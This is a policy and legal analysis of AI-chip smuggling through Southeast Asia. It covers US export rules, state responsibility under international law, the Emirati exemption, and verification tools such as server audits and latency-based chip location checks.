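The rule also contains a warning based on fault. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the Commerce Department would be "actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion of this IFR" (interim final rule). The department would consider consequences such as import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a downgrade of the country's status under American export controls. For the foreign people and firms involved, the bureau mentioned the Entity List and temporary export bans.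 The department committed only to monitoring and to considering such measures.

These consequences need different justifications. A new licence requirement for chips reduces the number that smugglers can get, so BIS could defend it on grounds of risk without showing that anyone in the country's government was at fault. Taxing or blocking imports of Malaysian rubber gloves, by contrast, would not reduce the number of servers passing through Malaysian ports, so it would make sense only as a punishment or as pressure to change policy. A downgrade falls in between, because it would presumably move the country into a less trusted group, which could make it harder to buy many controlled goods besides AI chips. The less directly a measure concerns chips, the more the case for it depends on proving that the government tolerated the diversion.

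The summary of the rule gives no test for "tolerate". The ordinary meaning suggests that a government must know about the evasion and choose not to act, but much would still depend on whose knowledge counts and how long a government may take to act. If the email that one Malaysian official allegedly received about Lui's servers counts as Malaysia knowing, the government did nothing visible for about a year. If knowledge begins when ministers learn of a problem, the police began investigating within about a month of Singapore's public statement, which is hard to call tolerance. The government's failure to look at Speedmatrix until November 2026 is harder to defend on either reading.

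Read literally, though, the warning does not cover any of this, because it refers to evasion of the November 2026 rule. To invoke the warning against Malaysia, Singapore or another partner state, BIS would have to point to something that happened on or after 19 November.

Rented computing power will probably be the hardest case. Malaysia's permit covers only shipments, so a Malaysian data centre that rents computing power to a Chinese company may break an American rule without breaking a Malaysian one. If the Malaysian government knows about the contract and does nothing, American officials could call that tolerance of evasion, while Malaysian officials could say they were applying their own law. A published test would have to specify whether a government must forbid what the United States forbids or only enforce its existing laws.

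## The partner governments' reply, and what international law asks of a state

Singapore and Malaysia answer American complaints by saying that they enforce their own laws, not another country's unilateral export controls. Singapore adds that most of the chips Nvidia bills to customers there never enter the country, and that Washington has been slow to share evidence. Whether this is a good answer depends on both the facts and international law, since it is harder to blame a government for neglecting a duty it does not have.

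### What the two governments enforce

Singapore's second trade minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament on 18 February 2025 that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it expected companies operating there to take them into account (CNA, *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US export controls*). The foreign minister added that the country's Strategic Goods (Control) Act gives effect to multilateral export regimes (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

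Multilateral regimes are groups of exporting countries that agree on common lists of goods to control. The main one for electronics with civilian and military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which adds an item to its list only if every member agrees. Russia is a member, so a control designed to keep AI chips from China and Russia has little chance of being added. The list covers some powerful computers, so a server might need a Singaporean permit, but it does not contain Washington's thresholds for AI chips. Chua (2025) reported that K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, promised to enforce the multilateral regimes. This was much less than Washington wanted.

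Suppose a dealer in Singapore wants to send AI servers to Shanghai. If he tells Dell that his own company will use them, he commits fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. If he buys them from a local firm that asks no questions, and fills in his customs forms truthfully, he still breaks American law by re-exporting them, but he may not have broken any Singaporean law. The government told businesses in an April 2025 advisory, described by WorldECR (2025), that it won't tolerate companies that use their association with Singapore to get around other countries' controls, but an advisory does not create a criminal offence.

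Malaysia's trade ministry used nearly the same words on 13 November 2026, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. But Malaysian law is now stricter on this point, because shipping American AI chips out of the country without a permit is an offence whether or not the exporter lied to the supplier.

By late November both governments had moved closer to enforcing American rules in practice. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Malaysia told its data centres that use the most advanced chips to follow the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) new rule. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* adds that it promised to tell operators not to host or serve the companies that BIS had blacklisted. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said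 on 24 November that his government was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore would in effect let American officials work on its territory without adopting their rules.

### Chips that are billed to Singapore but go elsewhere

Singapore's ministers attribute the gap between what Nvidia bills to the country and what it delivers there to companies that order and pay in Singapore for equipment they install elsewhere. Tan told parliament that physical deliveries there made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to October 2024, according to Heijmans (2025). Yong, in *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*, gives a figure of less than 2 per cent for Nvidia's full financial year.

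The ministers are probably right about the trade as a whole, but a small percentage of Nvidia's sales is still a lot of equipment. Nvidia took in about $35 billion that quarter, so 1 per cent would be $350 million. The original Aperia case involved over $390 million across about 15 months, which could easily fit within 1 per cent of sales at that rate.

Even when chips go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Johor, a company in Singapore may have signed the contract and told the supplier who would use them. Singapore's customs officers can't inspect chips that never enter the country, but its police can investigate a false statement made there. The low delivery figure is therefore a better defence of customs than of the police or the officials who register companies.

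Wong also said in November 2026 that the government tracks the chips that stay in Singapore and knows exactly how data centres deploy them, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a machine-compiled summary of press reports. If so, Singapore would find it hard to claim it did not know about any local data centre that rented most of its computing power to Chinese companies.

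### Who has failed to share evidence

On 12 November 2026, Singapore complained that it had received limited American help. According to the home affairs ministry's statement in CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026), the police wanted records from Super Micro to check what buyers in Singapore had declared. After the company cooperated only to a limited extent, officials asked the American government for help at a meeting on 7 July 2025, and from September they repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI.

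Super Micro disputes this, saying that it worked openly with the authorities and that Megaspeed was never a customer, according to RedState's *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026). American agencies have not offered their own account. The FBI did not reply to The Straits Times's questions for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, and the Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement of charges against Super Micro's co-founder. Prosecutors may not have wanted to share evidence while they were preparing those charges, though that would explain the delay before March 2026 better than the eight months of delay after it.

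American records could show what a buyer told Super Micro and where it delivered the servers, but probably not what happened to them in Malaysia. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had also asked Malaysia for information. But Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that his government had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Both statements could be true if the police had asked informally. Either way, Singapore's complaint about slow foreign help seems to apply to Malaysia as well as the United States.

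On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of companies that import Nvidia chips, telling parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). A list would help, but Malaysia is partly responsible for not having one. It could require import permits, and it does not make data centres disclose their end users. Some of the information was already in the trade records that revealed the shipments to Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix.

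Indonesia's response gives some support to the claim that partner governments act when Washington asks. Earlier in 2026, officials there raided Megaspeed's local office as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested and found unused server racks with no AI chips in them, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. A government that waits for a formal request may well search a building after any chips have been moved.

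### Pressure from Beijing

The partner governments also have to consider China. On 17 November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new American rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He promised unspecified steps to protect China's interests.

Companies may face a more direct threat from China, whose commerce ministry warned in May 2025 that companies applying American restrictions on Huawei's chips could violate the country's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Okun and Viterale, *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*). If Beijing took the same view of the November rule, a Malaysian data centre that cancelled a Chinese customer's contract to comply with BIS rules could face penalties in China. Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's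 data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, so the risk could affect much of the sector.

A government in this position can sensibly refuse to enforce American controls while prosecuting fraud or false customs declarations. It can seize a smuggled server under domestic law without appearing to take sides. Anwar drew a similar line on 1 December when he rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing and producing chips in Malaysia, according to Head Topics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers*. He was talking about investment, which Malaysia can welcome while still stopping unlicensed shipments at the airport.

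American allies have in the past resisted American export controls more strongly than Singapore, which tells its companies to take American rules into account. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment that used American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and Britain ordered several companies not to comply. Washington withdrew the measures that November.

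### When private conduct counts as a state's own

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules on when a state is responsible for breaking international law in its 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. A state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's own, and breaches an obligation it owes under international law. A state is therefore not responsible for everything that private people do on its territory.

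The Articles provide several routes to attribution, of which three matter most here:

- **State organs.** The acts of ministries, police forces, customs services and other organs count as the state's own. This holds even when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders, so long as they are acting in their official role. If a Malaysian customs officer took a bribe to clear a crate of servers, his decision would be attributable to Malaysia.
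- **Direction or control.** A private company's acts count if the state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct in question. General support for the company is not enough. A ministry that gave a data centre a tax break would not answer for its smuggling, but one that told it to buy servers for a Chinese customer would.
- **Later adoption.** A state can make private conduct its own by accepting it as such afterwards. In 1980 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that Iran had done this by endorsing and prolonging the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. Merely failing to condemn a smuggler would not go that far.

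Under Article 16, a state can also be responsible for knowingly helping another state break international law. This applies only if the act would also be unlawful for the helping state. The rule seems unlikely to cover chips, because China breaks no general rule of international law by acquiring them.

The Khan case also shows why attribution is not enough. Khan Research Laboratories belonged to the Pakistani state, so a lawyer could argue that its staff were acting as officials when they supplied centrifuges, even without permission. The opposing argument is that they used their jobs to run a private business. Musharraf's pardon probably does not amount to adoption, since he forgave Khan without presenting the sales as Pakistan's policy.

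But even if the sales were attributable to Pakistan, holding it responsible would have required showing that they breached one of its obligations. Libya had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and violated it, but Pakistan had never joined and did not have the same duties, so the last condition in Article 16 would probably not have been met. The legal case against Pakistan for the sales themselves would therefore have been weak even with better evidence of official involvement.

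### The duty to prevent harm by private people

A state can be responsible for its own failure to act even when the private conduct is not attributable to it. The standard is due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to stop private actors under the state's control from causing certain kinds of harm. A state can meet this duty and still fail to prevent the harm.

The ICJ stated an early version of this duty in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, when it held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, killing more than 40 sailors. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them because it had kept a close watch on the strait. The Court therefore held Albania responsible for failing to warn the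 ships.

The Court refused to assume that a government knows about everything that happens on its territory. But it allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, because a government cannot easily gather proof on another state's territory. American officials could reason similarly from a company's implausible purchases, provided the evidence left no reasonable doubt that the host government knew about them. The Court also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the strait for mines without permission, partly to collect evidence. American agents would likewise need Malaysia's consent to search a warehouse in Johor.

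In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, although it had not committed the genocide and had not been proved complicit in it. Serbia had not committed it because the Bosnian Serb forces were neither Serbian state organs nor under Serbia's effective control there. Complicity was not established because nobody had proved that Serbia's leaders supplied aid while fully aware of the genocidal plan. Serbia breached its duty to prevent because it had influence over the perpetrators, should have been aware of the serious risk, and did nothing to stop them that the Court could identify. The duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the Court said it was not laying down a general rule for every duty to prevent.

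In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on a shared river, the ICJ said that due diligence requires a government to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor private operators. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court applied the duty to emissions by private companies. It treated the standard as demanding, but said that what a state must do depends partly on its capabilities and the information available.

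If such a duty covered AI chips, Malaysia would do well on rules because it requires permits. Its seizures show some vigilance, but its lack of information about importers suggests poor monitoring. Singapore would do better on monitoring and prosecutions, but it would have to defend a law that apparently does not cover dealers who do not lie.

No such duty seems to exist. The *Corfu Channel* duty protects the rights of other states, and the United States has no general right under international law that other countries keep its chips out of China. The ICJ said in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment that no general rule limits a state's level of armaments unless that state has accepted one. Helping a country to build up its army lawfully may therefore harm its rivals without violating their rights, even if, as an American could object, chips that may strengthen a hostile army are at least as serious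 a matter as river pollution. A partner could still take on a duty by promising in a trade agreement to align its controls with Washington's.

### Resolution 1540 and the missing rule for AI

For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the Security Council imposed duties on every state through Resolution 1540. It adopted the resolution on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, and Pakistan voted for it. States must not support private groups that try to acquire such weapons, and must pass and enforce laws against such attempts. They must also control related materials, including their export, transit, re-export and end users. If the Malaysian government learned today that a factory was making centrifuge parts for export, it could not simply reply that its law did not cover them.

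The resolution requires states to have "appropriate" and "effective" controls, but it doesn't make a state responsible for every smuggler. States can disagree about what those two words require, and the committee that oversees the resolution reviews states' reports but cannot punish a state. Malaysia did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010. Even so, the duty had a lasting effect, because Malaysia used the same act in 2025 to require permits for AI chips.

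Reading Resolution 1540 to cover commercial AI servers for a Chinese cloud company would be a considerable stretch. The resolution defines related materials to include equipment on national control lists that could be used to design nuclear weapons, and advanced chips are on the American list partly because they could improve nuclear-weapons calculations. But the resolution is mainly about keeping weapons from private groups, and it does not clearly oblige Malaysia to adopt every item on an American list.

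No treaty in force or Security Council resolution appears to impose an equivalent duty for AI chips or model weights. The General Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding. The Security Council could create a duty, as it did in 2004, but China has a veto and would have little reason to accept a rule aimed at its own purchases. Singapore's claim that it has no legal obligation to enforce American chip controls therefore seems correct.

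### Refusing a licence and retaliating for a breach

That conclusion protects partner governments less than they might hope, because the United States can stop selling chips to a country without first showing that the country broke the law. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. In the *Nicaragua* case, the ICJ held that a state may stop trading with another when it wishes, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to continue. Cutting off aid to Pakistan or refusing it fighter jets in 2004 would usually have counted as retorsion too. China's charge of "economic coercion" therefore does not establish that the November rule is unlawful.

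Trade treaties can limit a state's freedom to restrict trade. The same 1986 judgment found that the American embargo on Nicaragua breached a friendship treaty between the two countries. The main agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) restricts the use of export licences to limit trade, and the United States, Malaysia and Singapore are all members. The United States would rely on the agreement's exception for essential security interests, which covers goods supplied indirectly to a military establishment. This defence is plausible for advanced chips, and the United States maintains that each country may decide for itself when the exception applies.

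A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that is lawful only as a response to another state's prior breach. Under the 2001 Articles, the injured state must first ask the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, except that it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate and aimed at bringing the other state back into compliance, and it should end once that state complies.

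This matters for BIS's warning that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions. If Washington blocked Malaysian rubber gloves because Malaysia had ignored chip smuggling, it would find the security exception harder to invoke, since gloves have no obvious connection with the military danger. It could call the ban a countermeasure only if Malaysia had breached an obligation to the United States, and tolerating evasion of a foreign country's export rule is not by itself such a breach. A licence requirement for chips has no such problem. Malaysia might still struggle to get a remedy for a glove ban, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019.

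### A scale of state involvement

Governments can still decide how to treat a partner according to what it knew and did. A scale with four levels helps to separate those judgments from the number of chips that passed through a country:

- **Unaware.** The government did not know about the diversion and could not reasonably have known.
- **Aware but unable.** It knew, and took the steps open to it, but lacked the evidence, the powers or the reach to stop the trade.
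- **Aware and unwilling.** It knew and had the means to act, but chose not to use them.
- **Complicit.** Officials directed the diversion or knowingly helped it.

Whether a country is unable or unwilling to act can change over time, and can differ between smuggling and renting out computing power. Inability also becomes a weaker excuse the longer a problem goes on. A government may lack an import register when it discovers the problem, but if it still has none two years later, it looks unwilling. Fear of Chinese retaliation explains why a government might choose not to act, but doesn't make it unable to.

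Pakistan belongs at least at the "aware and unwilling" level for Khan's sales. Musharraf wrote in his 2006 memoir that he had retired Khan from the laboratory in 2001 after suspecting him of secret dealings with North Korea, yet the network continued to supply Libya. If Tahir told the truth about flights carrying uranium and centrifuges from Pakistan, some officials were probably complicit. Khan claimed in 2008 that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea, but he had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. The American finding that the government was not involved in transferring weapon designs to Libya is a reason not to place the whole state at the highest level.

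Singapore was probably unaware of the Aperia scheme until the anonymous tip. Since then, it has known about the scheme but been unable to act on the servers that left for Malaysia. It has prosecuted people under its existing laws and asked other countries for the evidence it lacks. Singapore also knows that dealers can resell chips without lying, and it has chosen to leave this gap open when it could require a permit, as Malaysia does. Its plan to help American officials enforce their own rules may partly substitute for a permit requirement.

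Malaysia falls between "aware but unable" and "aware and unwilling." The permit requirement and the seizures support the first reading, but the government was slow to examine Speedmatrix and still does not require import permits.

A recent case will test how Malaysia enforces its permit requirement for chip exports. The Rakyat Post reported that on 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had traced a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, which had received it as a sample in late 2025. The newspaper wrote that Malaysia lacks specific laws against re-exporting chips, but the permit requirement had been in force for months when Gigabyte sent the rack. If the rack left Malaysia without a permit, Malaysian prosecutors would have a case under their own law.

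Thailand is the hardest state to classify. AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* says that Bloomberg identified the buyer in the Super Micro case as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative. That link is not evidence that officials knew what the company was doing or directed it. But the government almost certainly knew of the allegation after May 2026. In November a Thai vice minister of commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that Thailand did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely. Whether Thailand counts as unable or unwilling depends on how seriously it carries out that examination.

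| State | Provisional place | Evidence that would lower its responsibility | Evidence that would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2004 | Aware and unwilling; some officials probably complicit | Records showing that Khan hid the shipments from the officials who were meant to supervise him | Orders, payments or flight records tying senior officers to the sales |
| Singapore, 2026 | Aware but unable on servers sent to Malaysia; unwilling on resale without fraud | American confirmation that it withheld records Singapore needed | Proof that officials ignored warnings before the tip, or had enough evidence to charge Alice Huang when they let her leave |
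| Malaysia, 2026 | Between unable and unwilling | A prosecution over the Gigabyte rack, or prompt action on a list of importers | Proof that the official who allegedly heard about Lui's servers told superiors who then did nothing, or that he helped the smugglers |
| Thailand, 2026 | Unaware until 2026; not yet clear since | A police inquiry into OBON that began before American officials asked for one | Testimony from Ting-Wei Sun, or OBON's own records, showing that Thai officials knew where the servers were going |

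## The case for trading chip access for enforceable commitments

International law does not oblige Malaysia or Singapore to police American chips, but either government could commit in writing to do so in return for a secure supply. The United States would allow the exports and stop them if the government failed to meet its commitments.

Agreeing the terms beforehand has some advantages over the licence requirement of November 2026. BIS has warned countries not to "tolerate" evasion but has not explained the word. A government that had signed a list of duties would know what counted as failure, and would find it harder to complain if it lost access to chips under terms it had accepted. The Diffusion Rule made a rough version of this offer in January 2025. Under it, a government could have raised its country's chip allowance by giving security assurances. Washington's most generous offer since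 then has gone to the United Arab Emirates.

### The Emirati exemption

In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into country group A:5, which The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* describes as generally reserved for close American allies and partners. Most members of that group can buy advanced chips without a licence, but BIS kept a licence requirement for the Emirates and exempted a list of approved buyers. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the list contains:

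- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and Core42, two related Emirati AI companies.
- Eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries.

A sale is exempt from the licence requirement only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS says it will consider the applicant's compliance record. The National Law Review called this process "undefined", so an Emirati start-up may not know what to put in its application.

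The Emirati government's commitments in return are less clear. BIS credited it with a "commitment to implementing effective export controls" and referred to a May 2025 technology deal between the two countries. The agency also has an export control officer in the Emirates who works with the local authorities. But the rule sets no minimum number of inspections or deadline for reporting a missing server. Several of BIS's reasons had little to do with chips, such as the Emirates' help in a recent American military operation and its investments in the United States, which BIS valued at over $1 trillion.

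The rule also has no clause on breach. If G42 diverted chips, BIS would have to use its general powers to remove the company from the approved list or put it on the Entity List. It could do so quickly, since it made the July rule without first asking for public comment and could amend it the same way. Approval also does not exempt anyone from BIS's controls on particular end uses. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies is one of these controls, so it applies to an approved Emirati data centre too.

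The rule's automatic expiry of approvals would be worth copying. G42 and Core42 will lose their licence-free access on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS announces otherwise. With Megaspeed, by contrast, BIS's inaction allowed access to continue. However, G42 and Core42 can avoid having to reapply by becoming American companies before the deadline, and a change of nationality is little evidence that they have safeguarded their chips.

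The United States has specified who gets chips under its bargain with the Emirates, but it has been vague about what the Emirati government must do in return.

### What Malaysia and Singapore have offered

Malaysia is in almost the reverse position. Since July 2025 it has imposed a specific legal duty to obtain a permit before exporting American AI chips, and its customs officers have since seized servers. But Washington had promised no chips in exchange, and in November 2026 BIS put Malaysia under the licence requirement anyway. A Malaysian minister could fairly ask what the country gained by requiring permits. It may get more favourable review of each licence application, since BIS says it will weigh the quality of a country's controls.

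Malaysia also made a broader promise in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which it signed with the United States in October 2025. It agreed to align with American unilateral export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them, in return for tariff concessions rather than chips. The agreement could take effect only after each government had completed its own legal procedures. In November 2026, the Malaysian trade ministry was still saying that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, which suggests that it did not consider itself bound by the promise.

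The main gap in Malaysia's controls is that data centres have no duty to disclose who uses their chips, and closing it could be expensive. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Some of that business is lawful even under the new rule. A promise to stop smuggling would cost honest data centres very little, but some could lose most of their customers under a promise to stop renting to Chinese companies. Guaranteed access to chips would then be worth less to those data centres.

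Singapore has gone furthest in discussing an exchange. In December 2025 it joined the United States and five other countries in the Pax Silica Declaration, a statement on cooperation over AI and its supply chains. The Straits Times' *Singapore signs Pax Silica Declaration on AI, tech supply chain* reported that the declaration was non-binding, and BIS still put Singapore on its list eleven months later. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced the licence requirement, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for Singaporean users' "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*.

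Singapore had reason to hurry its talks with the US on chip access, because server makers including Dell and Super Micro had reportedly told buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to expect delays. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said the government had not confirmed any halt in deliveries. He added that it was reviewing its controls to prevent illegal trade in chips, according to the news agency Report's *Сингапур ведет переговоры с США о сохранении доступа к передовым чипам* (2026).

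On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said Washington wanted Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. Singapore's offer to let American officials carry out checks on its territory would be a real concession, but neither government has published terms, and nobody has said how many chips Singapore would receive in exchange or whether its companies would be exempt from licensing. Helberg promised continued access for "trustworthy entities", which suggests a list of approved companies like the Emirati one.

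The November rule also abolished the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, according to A&O Shearman. Under it, BIS could approve an operator in advance and then let it receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. If Washington wants Singaporean data centres to set a standard, it will need to create a similar authorisation.

### Counting servers

A promise to keep chips in the country is only useful if someone can tell when it has been broken. The usual method is the end-use check, but a short visit is easy to prepare for. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* reports that five people involved in smuggling told The Information in 2024 that they had got past recent inspections by Super Micro. Some buyers had copied the serial numbers of the servers they bought and stuck them on other machines, and others had changed the serial numbers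 stored in the server's software. The defendants in the Super Micro prosecution allegedly used a similar method with dummy servers a year later.

An agreement could make such tricks harder by requiring each company to list its servers by serial number and building, and an outside auditor to compare the list with the seller's delivery records. The comparison would expose a buyer that had received 917 servers and could account for only 200. But the auditor would need the seller's records, and Singapore's police complained that they could not get enough of these from Super Micro. The United States would therefore also have to commit to handing over sales records.

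Electricity use can also help show whether servers are real. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 2,107 servers that Super Micro's auditors recorded in August 2025 would have needed about 21 megawatts if they had been H100 machines running at full load, while dummies would have drawn almost nothing. But the alleged dummies were in warehouses, where real servers would also draw little power, so the agreement would have to require buyers to install their servers within a set period after delivery, for example three months.

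### How a chip can report its location

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software that data centres install to monitor their chips. It estimates a chip's location from the time messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to an Nvidia official quoted by Reuters in Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

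The method works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds can be at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres, which is consistent with it being in Johor. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip in Shanghai appear to have a Malaysian internet address by routing its messages through a computer in Johor, but the detour would only make the reply slower.

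Nvidia also has to know which chip replied. It can use attestation, in which the chip proves its identity with a secret key stored in its hardware. Typically, the checker sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the checker compares the signature with its records. Unlike a serial-number sticker, which someone can remove with a hair dryer, the key cannot be moved to another machine.

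The delay gives only a chip's maximum distance from the server checking it, so its usefulness depends on where the servers are. Bangkok is about 1,400 kilometres from Singapore, but cables do not run straight and equipment along the way adds time. If a chip in Bangkok took 30 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, it could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of Singapore, which includes Hong Kong and Guangzhou. Nvidia would need a server in Thailand to rule those cities out. The time a chip needs to compute its signature also matters, since 20 unexplained milliseconds would add 2,000 kilometres to the radius.

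A smuggler who extracted the secret key from a chip could put it on an ordinary computer in Johor and have that computer answer location checks in the chip's place. This would take considerable skill, and it would be much easier to disconnect the chip from the internet or delete the software. The checks therefore work only if someone treats a missing reply as a warning and investigates. Replies can also stop for innocent reasons, such as repairs or use at a secure site with no outside connection. Because a chip can move after it replies, the checks have to continue for as long as the chip is worth stealing.

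On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is about a third of the lowest estimate of how many chips smugglers moved to China in 2024 and 2025. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to customers who refuse. In 2025 the company planned to offer location checks first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation features than the H100, the chip in several of the smuggling cases. The requirement also does not cover trading companies and shell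 firms that buy servers without claiming to run a cloud business.

Even perfect location checks would not show who was using a chip. As Helberg said, knowing where a chip is installed "answers only half the question". A commitment about renting out chips therefore needs customer records too.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced chips, and would oblige chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would press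 American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. In early November the administration had not endorsed the three measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three in the final defence package. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. The whistleblower bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, has passed the Senate separately and awaits a House vote, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, which might have shortened the delay over Megaspeed.

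None of this would let anyone turn off a diverted chip. As introduced, the Chip Security Act did not require a kill switch, and Nvidia argued in August 2025 that they would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Without a kill switch, a partner that broke its promise would lose access to future chips but keep the ones it already had. The threat is therefore strongest while a country is still building its data centres, though the United States could still withhold replacements and spare parts from a country that has finished.

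### Making the seller answer first

Some critics in Washington blame the seller before the partner state. Nvidia and the server makers choose their customers, hold the delivery records and earn money on each sale. American officials can also punish them without anyone else's consent. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia "did not even enter Singapore". If so, the seller was better placed than Singapore's customs officers to know where the chips were going.

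A New York Times investigation, republished by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, found that Nvidia checked its customers poorly. About three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on the team responsible for following export law. Shipping records show that more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed in the eight months from July 2025, despite Nvidia's own block on sales to it. Earlier in 2025, four Nvidia executives had told Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the company prevented smuggling by looking at where customers were incorporated, who backed them, whether they had Chinese owners and whether they had enough electricity to run the chips.

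These are sensible checks on whether a buyer could use the chips, but they would not show whether it meant to keep them. A well-financed Malaysian company with its own data centre would pass them all, even if it planned to sell half its servers to a dealer in Hong Kong.

In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he doubted that smuggling was happening because the servers were too big to move unnoticed and a smuggler would lose access to Nvidia's parts and repairs. The Taiwanese indictment of August 2026 undermines his point about size. Prosecutors say the defendants moved the servers to China by sea, air and road, and that one of them texted a colleague to have the driver "prepare a forklift". Losing access to repairs is a real drawback, but buyers in China evidently wanted the servers anyway.

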